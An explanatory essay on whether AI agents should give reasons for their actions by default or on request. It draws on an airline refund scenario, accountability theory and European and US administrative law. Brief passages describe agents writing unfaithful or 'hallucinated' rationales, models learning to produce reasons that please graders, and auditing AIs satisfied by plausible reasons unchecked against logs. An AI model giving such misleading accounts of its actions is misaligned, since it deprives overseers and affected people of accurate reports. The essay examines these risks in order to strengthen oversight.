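# Should AI agents explain their actions by default or only on request?

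## What it means for an AI agent to give reasons

An AI agent is a computer program, usually built around a language model, that pursues a task by taking actions such as sending messages, changing records, and making or cancelling bookings. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text and leaves a person to decide what to do with it, an agent acts on its own, often with nobody watching. As companies use agents for more of their dealings with customers and staff, the people affected want to know why a claim failed or a file changed. An agent can explain every action by default, or only when someone with a right to an answer asks. Choosing between these is difficult, partly because the word "explanation" has several meanings.

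Researchers do not agree on what counts as an agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) catalogued 30 widely used products that shared four properties, without settling on a definition. Each system had to work with little supervision, pursue a high-level goal by breaking it into steps, change things outside the conversation, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. In practice, they looked for systems that could make at least three *tool calls* unaided and had permission to write to a computer as well as read from it. A tool call, the basic unit of action, names a tool, such as "send e-mail", and supplies the details the tool needs (*No Decision Without a Record*, 2026). For example, an airline's agent cancels a trip by calling a cancellation tool with a reservation number.

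### Log, trace, reason and explanation

An *action log* is an automatic record of what an agent did, when, and with which tool. Some logs are detailed. In the system that *No Decision Without a Record* examines, a separate service checks each tool call against the organisation's policy before it runs, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a human for approval. The software stores the call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique identifier. A reader of that log can learn which rules the call passed but may still not know why the agent made it. Vispute and Kadam (2026), in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, think this gap is general because existing tools record the mechanics of a run well but are not designed to record why the agent chose each action or what it concluded from each finding.

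A *reasoning trace* is the text a model writes while working towards an answer or an action. It can include abandoned plans and unchecked guesses, and it isn't written for a particular reader. *From Features to Actions* (2026) treats such traces as necessary but insufficient for explaining an agent. It recommends linking each intention in the trace to the matching log entry, to reveal any difference between what the agent wrote and what it did.

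A *stated reason* is the agent's own account of why it took an action, whether or not anyone has asked for one. It can be *contemporaneous*, given at the moment of the action, or *after-the-fact*, given later, usually in reply to a challenge. Either kind may not be *faithful*, meaning that it may not report what actually drove the action, and researchers have to test for this because they can't tell from the text alone. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) draws a distinction about human record-keeping that applies well to agents. Passive measures capture events automatically, while active measures require somebody to write down what the machine cannot capture, such as the note a programmer attaches to a change in the code. Logs are passive, but a stated reason exists only if the *operator*, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for it, has arranged for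 the model to write one.

The remaining item is the *explanation prepared for a particular reader*, which somebody selects and translates from the other material. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build such explanations after a run has finished. They turn the stored record of tool calls, results and any notes the agent wrote into a step-by-step report, and then into a short narrative for people without technical training. Their method counts a point as established only where it can cite a place in the record, so it exposes steps where the agent treated something as fact without support in the record. In their experiments, these reports matched the record much better than reports from a language model that was simply asked to write one. But an explanation can describe every step accurately and still contain no reason that the agent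 gave.

Guidance for developers already calls for several of these. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls and outcomes, keep reasoning traces alongside them, and build interfaces where end users can inspect what the agent did on their behalf.

### When a reason is written and when anyone sees it

"By default or on request" combines two choices. The operator has to decide when the agent writes a reason and when someone can read it. Each can happen by default or on request, which gives four designs.

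| Design | When the agent writes a reason | When someone reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Write and show | At every action | Straight away |
| Write and file | At every action | When an entitled person asks |
| Write when asked | After a request | When the answer arrives |
| Log only | Never | Never; readers have the action log |

The "write and show" and "write and file" designs both count as *reasons by default*, because the agent produces a reason whether or not anyone asks for one. A company that files its reasons and a company that writes nothing until a complaint comes in could both truthfully tell customers that they explain decisions on request. Customers may not notice the difference, but an auditor will, because the first company wrote its reason before the dispute and the second wrote its answer knowing what the complaint was. An operator can also mix designs, for example by filing reasons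 for refunds and keeping only a log of seat changes.

### One refusal and one cancellation

Agents are often tested on airline customer service. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a set of simulated service tasks, gives the agent a written policy for booking, changing and canceling flights and handling refunds, and the agent must refuse requests that break it. In the version that *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reproduces, one reservation can hold five passengers and the agent can cancel only the whole trip. Real airlines are close to using similar agents. Amadeus (2026), a travel-technology company, reports successful tests of a voice agent that finds a booking, interprets a request to change it, offers alternatives and starts the payment.

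Suppose Marta has two linked reservations, one for her flight to Lisbon and one for the flight home, which she shares with Jonas, a colleague who is already there. The airline cancels her outbound flight and moves her to the next morning. She stays at home and later asks the airline's agent for a refund. The agent must record one of the three causes in the benchmark's policy: a change of plan, a flight the airline cancelled, or something else. It wrongly records a change of plan and therefore refuses the refund. Because of the same error, it applies a no-show rule, under which a passenger who skips the outbound flight loses the return, and cancels the second reservation. Jonas, who has never dealt with the agent, loses his seat too.

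Under write and show, Marta immediately reads that the airline refused her refund because she changed her plans. She knows this is false and can object the same evening, while the seats home may still be free. The airline keeps the reason given for each refusal and can count how many cite "change of plan". An auditor can compare Marta's stated reason with the log to check whether the agent ever looked up what had happened to the outbound flight. Jonas gets no explanation unless the airline has decided to show reasons to every passenger the action affects.

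People can also still have questions after an agent gives a reason. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) describes people who saw an explanation beside each step of an agent's work. They liked having the explanations but often found them not detailed enough. One complained that the agent had several options and never explained why it picked the one it did, and three wanted to ask it follow-up questions. Marta might well want to know why the agent thought she had changed her mind, which a one-line reason would not explain.

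Write and file leaves the auditor almost as well off. The reason is recorded just as early, and the auditor can look up refusals that nobody disputed. Vispute and Kadam propose a detailed version of this design, with separate fields at every step for what the agent intended, observed and inferred. Marta is worse off, because she sees only the refusal and has to ask for the reason. Many people in her place would not ask. Heinz (2026), in *Air passenger rights reform*, cites a European Consumer Organisation figure that only 38 per cent of passengers entitled to compensation claim it. Those passengers had at least €250 at stake, so it would be surprising if more of them asked for an explanation.

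Under "write when asked", no reason exists until Marta complains, perhaps three weeks later. The airline then has a model write an answer from her complaint and whatever records the airline stored. The log shows a missed flight and a cancellation, so the model may well reply that she failed to board. That is a reasonable justification for cancelling her return flight, but it doesn't explain why she was refused a refund, and it omits the mistaken cause on which the refusal was based. An auditor can check the reply against the log but has no earlier statement to compare it with. The airline avoids writing many explanations that no one would read, but it cannot count the bad reasons affecting customers who didn't complain.

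The log alone shows less about a refusal than about a cancellation, because cancelling takes a tool call, while the agent can refuse just by sending a message, without changing any record. Even a successful cancellation call doesn't prove that the agent applied any rule. In the airline rules that *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, the cancellation tool does not check whether the rules permit a cancellation, so the agent has to check before calling it. Marta can dispute the outcome but must guess at the reasons for it. The airline's engineers can learn more, especially if they use a method like that of Vineis and colleagues. If the record contains no lookup of the outbound flight's status, they know the agent had no basis for "change of plan". If the lookup is there, they can't tell whether the agent misread the result or applied the wrong rule to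 it, since both errors could leave identical entries.

European law will soon settle part of this for airlines. Heinz reports that from mid-2027 they will have 30 days to pay a compensation claim or justify rejecting it, and the Centre for Aviation's *EU reaches agreement on EU261 passenger rights regulation revisions* (2026) specifies a "clear justification". If Marta had claimed compensation for the cancelled flight, any design except log only could have produced a reply in time. Under log only, a member of staff would have had to write it. But the reply goes to the person who claimed, so Jonas again would not receive one. According to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights* (2026), the same reform bans no-show policies for return flights. This helps Jonas more, because the agent would have no such rule to apply.

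### Who answers, and to whom

Reasons matter to oversight because they contribute to accountability, a term people use loosely for almost anything good about an institution. Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gave the term a narrower meaning that AI researchers now often use. It defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens had officials and public bodies in mind as the actors, and the forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The possibility of consequences is essential, because without it the actor is only providing information. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish anyone but can expose a failing and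 leave parliament to apply pressure.

In the airline case the actor is the airline. Bovens allows an organisation to be the actor, so outsiders don't have to find out who contributed to a decision. With an agent, the contributors could include the company that trained the model, the firm that built the booking tools and the staff who wrote the refund policy. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask what it would take for software agents themselves to give accounts, demand them from others and improve as a result. An agent could plausibly do much of the informing and some of the answering. But the airline pays Marta's refund or any fine, so the duty to answer has to stay with the airline.

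By this standard, a log does only part of the informing. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a log can be evidence in an accountability procedure but is not the procedure itself. Nobody can cross-examine a log, and having one does not oblige the airline to reply to Marta or find Jonas another seat. Written reasons have the same limit. Bovens requires an explanation to address a specific forum. Reasons that an agent files routinely, for no one in particular, are closer to transparency, which he considers a precondition of accountability rather than a form of it. Marta alone is a weak forum because she can question the airline but cannot make it pay. A court can make it pay, and will want more information from the file than she does.

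Bovens calls this last difficulty the problem of many eyes: each forum wants different information and applies its own standards. Shi and DiFranzo apply this to AI agents. A user such as Marta needs a clear account of the actions that matter and of what she can still change. The operator needs current warning signs and the status of any case the agent has passed to a human. An auditor needs the policy version, the agent's permissions and the stored decisions. An *affected person*, someone whose interests the action touches whether or not they use the agent, may need only the action that involved them, the authority behind it, the name of the responsible organisation and a way to get the action corrected.

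No single text can do all of this. The full record would reveal Marta's messages and perhaps her payment details to Jonas, while the two sentences that suit Marta would be useless to an auditor. Chappidi and colleagues ask for information that is relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the forum, and a text can meet that test for one reader but not another. Shi and DiFranzo propose preparing separate views for separate readers and linking them all to one identifier for the action, so that a later explanation cannot depart from the event it describes.

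Jonas would need that identifier most, and he is the least likely to have it. In their audit of 63 papers and documents about agents, Shi and DiFranzo found only one that clearly described a way to challenge an action. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the agents in their index do not by default disclose to third parties that they are AI. Jonas may discover at the check-in desk that his seat is gone, with no sign that an agent cancelled it, and a right to reasons on request is of little use to him until somebody tells him there was a decision.

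## The arguments for and against routine reasons

Most of the arguments about when an AI agent should explain itself began as arguments about judges and civil servants. Mashaw (2007), in *Reasoned Administration*, compared American and European law and found that courts in both treat reasons mainly as a means to other ends. Reasons let a judge check a decision and help the person affected decide whether to challenge it. These are claims about what reasons achieve, so they could hold for a government department but not for an airline's AI agent.

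### The case for reasons by default

People can't ask for the reasons behind an action they don't know about, and Jonas didn't know about the cancellation. But he arguably needed a notice more than an explanation. A one-line message with a link for asking why would cost the airline less and still let him complain in time. Mashaw describes a similar rule in a European code of conduct for officials. When a decision affects many people in the same way, everyone gets a standard statement, and anyone who asks gets a detailed one.

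A notice helps Marta less, because she already knows that the airline refused her refund. She can learn only from the reason that the airline wrongly recorded a change of plan. An operator could measure how much reasons help by sending some customers a bare notice and others a notice with a reason, then counting how many wrong decisions each group catches. Even a legal right to reasons may not cover people like Jonas. Mashaw points out that American law generally gives no such right to people who suffer indirectly from an official decision about somebody else.

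A reason written at the time of a decision is also harder to invent than a later one, because the writer doesn't yet know what anyone will object to. Mashaw's example is *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The US Secretary of Transportation had chosen a route for an interstate highway without recording why. When opponents sued, he and other officials gave sworn statements of their reasons. The Supreme Court called these "post hoc" rationalisations and declined to base its review on them. It sent the case back to a lower court, which could make the Secretary testify. Officials can normally avoid such questioning by recording their reasons at the time, which gives them a practical motive to do so.

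But a reason written early can still be invented. *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (Schauer, 2009) describes the view of the Legal Realists, a school of American legal thinkers, that judges often sense the right outcome first and look for legal support afterwards. If so, those judges have invented their reasons before they publish anything. Writing the reason early stops the airline from fitting it to Marta's complaint, but the agent can still fit it to a refusal it has already settled on. Researchers could measure how much early writing helps by setting up cases where they know what caused the action, then checking whether the early or the late reason names that cause more often.

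A more ambitious claim is that having to write a reason improves the decision itself. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, describe the usual expectation that writing makes judges deliberate more and that the added accountability keeps them closer to the law. Judges sometimes speak of a judgment that "will not write". Schauer takes the phrase as a sign that the outcome comes before the argument for it. The phrase also suggests that judges sometimes can't find an argument for the outcome, and in those cases a duty to write would do some good.

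Schauer argues that reasons also constrain the people who give them, because a reason is almost always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says they are carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that they would carry one whenever rain is forecast. Similarly, a court that gives a reason commits itself, much like someone making a promise, to follow that reason in later cases unless it can point to a difference. If the airline's agent tells Marta that passengers who change their plans get no refund, it has stated a rule about all such passengers, and a passenger it treats differently next week can quote that rule.

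Courts do break these commitments. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), the US Supreme Court struck down racial restrictions in property deeds, reasoning that private discrimination becomes an act of the state when a court enforces it. Taken literally, that reason would have covered every discriminatory will, contract and trespass claim that reached a court, and the Court was unwilling to go that far. Anyone who wants to avoid the problem can write a narrow reason or a vague one. Schauer thinks this can be sensible rather than lazy, since a court can't foresee every case a broad reason will govern and may want to stay free to decide some of them differently.

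Vague reasons can also be honest. Fallon (2017), in *A Theory of Judicial Candor*, separates a narrow standard, under which judges must not write what they believe to be false or misleading, from a broader one, under which they must also disclose weak points in their reasoning and motives that may have influenced it. "Our policy does not allow a refund in this case" could meet the narrow standard, yet Marta would learn nothing from it. Writing reasons counts as a discipline only if it improves decisions as well as paperwork. Testing this requires giving the same cases to people with and without a duty to write reasons and comparing their error rates.

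Some faults are visible only across many records, such as when a thousand refusals cite a change of plan on flights the airline cancelled. An airline that writes reasons only for people who complain would have reasons for only some of these refusals, and those might not be typical.

However, the airline could find this fault without any reasons, by comparing its refusals with its list of cancelled flights. Where an auditor does need reasons, a random sample may be enough. If a fault affects one action in a hundred, a sample of 500 will include an example more than 99 per cent of the time, but if it affects one in 100,000, the same sample will miss it more than 99 per cent of the time. So this argument supports giving a reason for every action only when the faults are rare, serious and invisible in the log. Auditors could learn how common such faults are by planting some and checking which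 ones they can find in the log, in a sample of reasons and in the full set.

### The case for reasons on request

Giving reasons by default adds work to every action, while most of the benefit seems to go to the few people who dispute one. Courts accept this argument in their own work. Schauer notes that a trial judge who rules on an objection usually just says "sustained" or "overruled", because explaining every ruling would bring trials to a standstill. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which Mashaw discusses, the Supreme Court made this trade-off a general test for procedures. Judges must weigh the private interest at stake, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce the risk of error, against the burden on the government.

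The same comparison works for an agent. Suppose writing a reason costs *c*, and a fraction *q* of actions lead to a request. Giving reasons by default then costs an extra (1 − *q*)*c* per action. This is worthwhile if it is less than *pv*, where *p* is the chance that a routine reason exposes an error that would otherwise have stood, and *v* is the loss from such an error. For example, if routine reasons expose one extra error in 10,000 refusals, and each error costs a customer €300, they are worth 3 cents per refusal. The probability *p* is hard to estimate because errors that nobody noticed don't show up in complaints.

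Dissenting in a 1972 Supreme Court case about public employment, Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that "it is not burdensome to give reasons when reasons exist", a remark that Mashaw quotes with approval. This is a good reply to an official who has no reason, but a weaker one to Schauer's trial judge, who presumably has a reason for sustaining an objection and would still need time to state it.

A better reply is that a decision can be wrong even if nobody complains. According to consumer figures that Heinz cites, most air passengers entitled to compensation never claim it, so an airline that receives few complaints may still be making many mistakes. It could check by reviewing a random sample of undisputed refusals.

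People who write for a reader also learn what the reader will accept. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that sophisticated officials learn to produce documents that survive review, whatever their actual reasoning was. Explaining can also become an enormous burden. In Caputo's example, changing one number in an American air-quality standard took three years and a 200-page explanation, although the statute asks for a "concise" one. Judges also write for audiences, and in a talk on judicial sincerity, Schwartzman lists grounds on which some theorists would let them sacrifice candour, including good relations with colleagues and the perceived legitimacy of the court.

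Reasons given on request are, if anything, more exposed to this pressure, because whoever answers Marta is writing for a named reader with a known complaint and possibly a lawyer. The argument favours waiting for a request only if writing thousands of reasons makes them worse, perhaps because the writer settles on wording that nobody questions. Readers would then rate the reasons more highly over time, but the reasons would not match the real causes of the actions any better.

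A complete file of reasons may also make people less careful. Caputo warns about automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without checking it, and suggests looking for reviewers who approve cases faster than anyone could read them. A supervisor who finds a sensible reason beside every refusal might well stop opening the cases. But bare refusals don't keep supervisors alert either, and an operator can file reasons without showing them to the supervisor. For the highest-stakes decisions, Caputo would have reviewers write their own justifications. Planted errors could also test whether seeing the agent's reasons makes supervisors less careful, since they would then catch fewer of the errors.

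Routine reasons also raise a privacy concern. A reason for refusing a refund might mention an illness or a suspicion of fraud, and an airline that wrote one for every refusal would accumulate many such remarks. But answering on request also depends on stored information. Cranefield and Oren point out that an agent that may have to account for its actions later may need to decide beforehand what information to keep. To be able to answer Marta, the airline must keep enough that most of the private facts are already in its files. A written reason mainly adds the agent's inferences, such as a guess that she is lying. The airline can easily check how much this matters by counting how many reasons in a sample contain something sensitive that the log does not. For trade secrets, Caputo suggests using courts' existing power to let the judge and the challenger's experts see the material while restricting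 its release to the public.

### Reasons as a matter of respect

Mashaw argues that giving reasons matters apart from its results. He draws on the philosopher John Gardner, who holds that rational beings need reasons for what they do if their lives are to make sense to them. Mashaw infers that an authority that acts on people without giving reasons treats them as objects, and writes that "authority without reason is literally dehumanizing". If a similar duty applied to the airline, it would owe Marta a reason even if giving reasons never exposed a mistake.

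This argument concerns democratic governments, not companies such as airlines. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) makes a related argument that does cover private companies, at least those whose systems exercise power that people experience as public, such as social media platforms. Abiri judges that power by whether people accept it as rightful, and argues that even accurate decisions look arbitrary to them without reasons they can follow. Surveys could test this claim, whereas no experiment could refute Mashaw's. Where explaining every output isn't feasible, Abiri would allow an operator to publish the principles the system follows, send short letters of reasons for decisions with significant consequences, and let people request a review.

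Respect also seems to require giving the reason to somebody. A reason left unread in the airline's files does not serve Marta's dignity, so this argument supports write and show much more than write and file. The argument may even be compatible with giving reasons only on request, as long as Marta knows she can ask.

### Proposals to apply the legal arguments to AI

In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, Caputo (2025) compares letting AI systems do some of the work of regulating AI to legislatures giving power to government agencies. The agencies know more than the legislatures do, but may come to pursue different aims. Courts often can't judge whether an agency's technical conclusions are correct, but they can check that it considered the evidence and gave reasons, and the law requires those to be its true reasons. Caputo thinks similar requirements for AI would provide at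 least a "partial guarantee" of good decisions, but warns that the analysis is preliminary and that much of administrative law doesn't fit AI.

Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, also treat legal reason-giving as a possible blueprint. They say it makes decisions more legitimate and partly makes up for the public's limited ability to oversee its agents in real time. They concede that current technical methods for explaining AI systems are often unreliable and fail to capture the reasons for a system's outputs. This concession is serious because the legal model depends on the reasons being true.

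Caputo's 2026 article argues that judges should rely less on reasons and ask instead whether an agency has properly tested, monitored and documented its AI system, an approach Caputo calls "deference to audit". Making agencies translate AI outputs into ordinary reasons, Caputo argues, would invite after-the-fact rationalisation and show judges only that the agency can produce a plausible account. Yet the same article recommends individual explanations for people who lose benefit claims, telling them what evidence was missing and what would help on appeal, because AI makes these much cheaper to write. The two recommendations are compatible, since an explanation can help someone contest a decision even if only an audit can establish that the system works. An operator who followed both would still have to test its system, even if it gave reasons for every decision.

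### Where agents differ from officials

Officials explain themselves partly because, as Mashaw notes, their superiors, politicians and courts can all impose unpleasant consequences on those who do it poorly. An agent has no career or reputation of its own. Cranefield and Oren expect that a rational software agent would still put more effort into goals it must account for, to avoid sanctions, but without the excessive caution that accountability can cause in people. That may be true of an agent whose designers make it weigh sanctions. For an ordinary airline agent, the nearest thing to a sanction is retraining. If developers reward reasons that graders like, the model may learn to write likeable reasons, so it can be under pressure to satisfy the reader even without a career to protect.

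The discipline argument is weakened most, because much of the discipline of writing probably comes from its difficulty. A judge who can't make an argument work has to think again, while a language model can write a fluent argument for either outcome in seconds. Caputo describes "hallucinated rationales", which cite factors that did not determine the decision or evidence that isn't in the record. Marshall's remark doesn't help here, since a model can easily give reasons even when none exist. Writing reasons could still impose some discipline if the model does it before acting rather than afterwards, because its earlier text affects what it produces next and so might change the action.

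Schauer's argument about commitment is also weaker for agents. A court knows its own precedents, but an agent may start each case with no memory of the last, so the airline would have to store the reasons and compare them itself. On the other hand, a general reason is easier to test when it comes from an agent. If the agent refused Marta a refund because she changed her plans, it should grant the refund when the record shows that the airline cancelled her flight. Engineers can change that one entry and rerun the case fifty times, which is impossible with a judge. Caputo recommends checks of this kind, which compare the claimed reason with the system's behaviour in similar cases.

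An agent's lack of memory also strengthens the case for giving reasons at the time of the action. The Secretary of Transportation could at least testify about what he was thinking, but a model that answers Marta's complaint weeks later reads the file much as a stranger would.

The arguments about the people around the agent hardly change. Jonas knows no more about a decision by software than about one by a clerk, private details are just as sensitive, and supervisors are at least as likely to skim. The argument from patterns becomes stronger because a fault in a shared AI system affects every case the system handles. Caputo observes that a correction also reaches every case, whereas correcting one biased official among thousands does little for the system as a whole.

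AI agents can write reasons with little effort, which weakens the argument that giving them by default is too much work, but people still need just as long to read them. An airline might produce a million reasons a month and have the staff to read a few hundred. Caputo suggests that other AI systems could audit every case and pass the hard ones to people. If an auditing system read only the reasons, an agent could satisfy it by writing plausible ones, so the system would also need to check them against the log.

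## Law that requires reasons without a request

Public authorities in Europe and the United States must give reasons for many of their decisions even if nobody asks. The laws in this section would not bind the private airline that refused Marta a refund. They are still useful to an operator that wants its agent to explain itself by default, because legislators and judges have had to decide which decisions need reasons, how detailed the reasons should be, and what happens if they are late or missing.

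The expected content is much the same everywhere. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) give a simplified definition for programmers who automate public decisions. An authority must state the legal basis for its decision and show how the facts led to it, so that the person affected can understand and contest it. "Your refund request was unsuccessful" leaves out both the basis and the facts, while "You changed your plans, and our rules give no refund for that" includes them, although in Marta's case the explanation is false.

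### The European Union

Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires the EU's legal acts to "state the reasons on which they are based". This covers general regulations and decisions about a single company, including decisions that nobody is likely to dispute. Article 41(2)(c) of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes the same duty part of a right to good administration. Both provisions bind EU institutions, while national authorities mostly follow national rules.

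The treaty does not say how detailed reasons must be, so the EU's Court of Justice has had to decide. Under the Court's test, reasons must "disclose in a clear and unequivocal fashion the reasoning followed by the institution" (quoted in Brandes, *Record Sufficiency*, 2026). The detail required depends on the case. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court said that an institution need not discuss every relevant fact and point of law. In *Papiers peints de Belgique v Commission* (1975), it accepted brief reasons, such as a reference to earlier decisions, for a decision that follows a settled line, but required a fuller account for one that goes noticeably further than earlier decisions.

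Even the broadest duty in this section can operate partly on request. When thousands of people apply for EU jobs, the Court allows the selection board to tell rejected candidates only the criteria and their result at first, and to give individual explanations later to those who expressly ask (*Verzyck v Commission*, 1983).

The Court treats missing reasons and wrong reasons as separate faults. As Brandes explains, a missing or inadequate statement of reasons is a procedural defect, whether or not the decision was right. In *Sytraval* the Court criticised the lower court for failing to distinguish between the two. The distinction matters because EU judges must raise a lack of reasons even if the person suing has not, but will consider whether the decision was wrong only if that person argues it.

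Suppose the airline were an EU institution. If it had told Marta only that it refused her refund, a court could annul the refusal without deciding whether she was entitled to the money. If it had told her that it refused because she had changed her plans, that would probably be enough as a statement of reasons, because it is clear and specific. Marta would then have to prove that the reason was untrue, but she would at least know what to disprove.

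An institution must normally give its reasons with the decision. In *Michel v Parliament* (1981), the Court held that an institution that leaves them out cannot fix this by letting the person learn them during the court case. By then, the person has already had to decide whether to sue.

### Germany

Germany's Administrative Procedure Act dates from 1976. The federal interior ministry (BMI), in *VwVfG (en)* (1976), notes that every state has passed a law that either largely copies the Act or refers to it. Tax and social security have their own codes.

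Section 39 of the Act requires reasons for written and electronic decisions in individual cases. The authority must give the main factual and legal grounds that led to its decision. If it had discretion, it should also show the considerations it started from. The authority must therefore give its actual grounds, even if better ones were available. A spoken decision needs no reasons at first, but if a person with a legitimate interest promptly asks for written confirmation, the confirmation must include them.

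One exception is that an authority need not explain a decision that gives an applicant what they asked for, unless it interferes with somebody else's rights. Under a rule like this, an agent that cancelled a shared booking at Marta's request would still have to explain the cancellation, because Jonas would lose his seat too. An authority also need not explain what the person already knows or can easily see.

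The exception closest to AI agents covers authorities that issue similar decisions in large numbers or with the help of automatic equipment. It applies only if the circumstances of the individual case also make reasons unnecessary. Bavaria's act, the *BayVwVfG*, has the same exception and condition. In *Germany*, a survey of the country's law on automated decisions, Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026) think the exception should be read narrowly because of its wording. They report that it now seems unnecessary given what technology can do, and that one legal commentary calls it *totes Recht*, dead law. If anything, they see more need for reasons in automated decisions, because outsiders find these hard to follow.

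German law is lenient when an authority fails to give the required reasons. Section 45 lets the authority supply them even during a court case, until the end of the last stage at which judges examine the facts. If the omission made someone miss the deadline for a challenge, the delay does not count as their fault. Under section 46, a person cannot have a decision annulled for a procedural fault alone if the fault obviously did not affect the outcome. An authority that omits its reasons may therefore lose little more than the time it takes to write them later, which gives it a weaker motive than an EU institution has to write them at the start.

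### France and the Netherlands

France's Code on Relations between the Public and the Administration, which incorporated a 1979 law, gives people a right to learn without delay the reasons for certain unfavourable individual decisions about them. French law does not require reasons for every decision, and the Code lists the kinds it covers, including penalties, withdrawals of something already granted, and refusals of a benefit that the law guarantees to anyone who meets the conditions. A refund like Marta's would belong in that last group if a public body owed it. The reasons must be in writing and include the legal and factual considerations behind the decision.

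In two situations, people have a right to reasons only if they ask for them. The first is an absolute emergency, when the authority can act without giving reasons. The second is when an authority never answers an application, which can count as a refusal. In both cases, the authority has a month to reply to the request for reasons. After a refusal by silence, the time limit for going to court does not run out while the person waits, and they have two months to file after receiving the reasons. This prevents an authority from defeating a challenge by answering slowly.

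French judges can annul a decision because it lacks adequate reasons. But since the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, decided *Hallal* in 2004, an authority that gave reasons has been able to defend its decision in court on a different ground. The new ground must have existed at the time of the decision, the other side must have a chance to reply, and the judge must be satisfied that the authority would have made the same decision on that ground alone.

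The Netherlands starts from a broader duty. Article 3:46 of its General Administrative Law Act requires every decision to rest on sound reasons, and article 3:47 requires the authority to state them when it announces the decision, or within a week if urgency makes that impossible. Article 3:48 lets the authority omit the reasons when it can reasonably assume that nobody needs them, but it must provide them as soon as possible if someone with an interest in the decision asks within a reasonable time.

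The Dutch exception removes only the duty to state reasons. The decision must still rest on sound reasons, so an authority that grants a routine permit without giving any should be able to explain it the next day. A human official probably could, but an AI agent may have no memory of the case and would need stored records to explain it.

### The United States

The main American rule for everyday decisions is section 555(e) of title 5 of the US Code, part of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Asimow (2023) examined it in *Fair Procedure in Informal Adjudication*, written for the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure. When an agency denies a written application, petition or other request, it must promptly notify the person and include "a brief statement of the grounds for denial". The agency can omit the statement if it is confirming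 an earlier denial or if the denial is self-explanatory.

Courts have applied this rule to parole, military discharges and many other matters. In *United Airlines v. TSA* (2021), the court held that the Transportation Security Administration had to explain why it refused to refund fees the airline had paid by mistake. The rule would easily cover a refund refusal like Marta's, but not the cancellation of Jonas's seat, because he had not asked for anything an agency could deny.

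The statement of reasons can be very short. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a federal official had refused to license a new bank, saying little more than that the factors in its favour were "not favorable". The Supreme Court called the explanation curt but accepted it, because it showed that the official thought the area could not support another bank. Other judges have expected the duty to improve how agencies make decisions. In *Roelofs v. Secretary of the Air Force* (1980), an appeals court said, without experimental evidence, that giving reasons makes an agency focus on the values its decision serves, "releasing the clutch of unconscious preference and irrelevant prejudice".

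Under the stricter American rule, courts judge an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped the managers of a utility company from profiting on shares they bought while the company was reorganising, saying that fairness rules developed by the courts required this. The Supreme Court disagreed, and refused to uphold the order on grounds that the Commission could have given but had not. The Commission then reconsidered, reached the same result on the basis of its own experience with reorganisations, and won when the case returned to the Court in 1947.

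*Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) applied the rule to a decision affecting about 700,000 people. In 2017 the department had ended DACA, a programme that protected immigrants from deportation if they had arrived as children. Its short memorandum relied on the Attorney General's view that the programme was illegal. After a lower court found this inadequate, a new Secretary wrote a second memorandum that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider them. The department could have made a new decision for new reasons, but because it chose to defend the old one, it could only elaborate on its original reasons. The Court found those insufficient, partly because the department had not considered how people had come to rely on the programme. According to Brandes, the Court justified the timing rule by saying that it makes agencies more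 accountable and spares everyone from having to respond to reasons that keep changing.

Court enforcement may be weaker than these rulings suggest. Asimow thinks a lawsuit is impractical for most people who are unhappy with an informal agency decision, because lawyers are expensive and relief often comes too late. A person who wins because the reasons were missing usually gets only a new decision, and the agency often reaches the same result with a better explanation, as the Commission did in *Chenery*.

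### Why the record matters more in America

The *Chenery* rule makes the administrative record, the file of what an agency considered and why, central to any court case. Cane (2015), in *Records, Reasons and Rationality in Judicial Control of Administrative Power*, found that the record matters much less in England and Australia. Judges in neither country have created a general duty for officials to give reasons. Australian statutes fill most of that gap, though several require reasons only on request. Where officials have no such duty, a court can uphold a decision even if the reasons offered for it are bad.

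English courts restrict reasons given after a decision. An authority may bring evidence that amplifies or explains its original reasoning, but it may not improve on the decision with what Cane's sources call "after-the-event rationalisation". Cane observes that nobody can say exactly where the line between explanation and improvement falls. If the airline's agent first told Marta "change of plan" and later wrote that she had not used her outbound ticket, the later message might count as either.

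Cane attributes the difference to how each country distributes power. In the United States, the President, Congress and the courts share control of the federal agencies, and none of them fully commands an agency. Agencies therefore had to justify their power themselves, first by their expertise and later by letting interested groups take part in their decisions. Both justifications depend on showing that a decision follows from evidence and argument, and the record is there to show this. English civil servants serve only the government of the day, which answers to Parliament. Their authority comes from their ministers and depends less on how well they reason.

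This is a historical hypothesis about three countries, but it may also apply to agents. An airline's agent resembles the English civil servant because it has one master. Managers who dislike how it handles refunds can inspect it, change its instructions or switch it off. Marta and a regulator can do none of these things, so they depend much more on reasons and records. An airline that collected only the reasons its managers find useful would probably collect too few.

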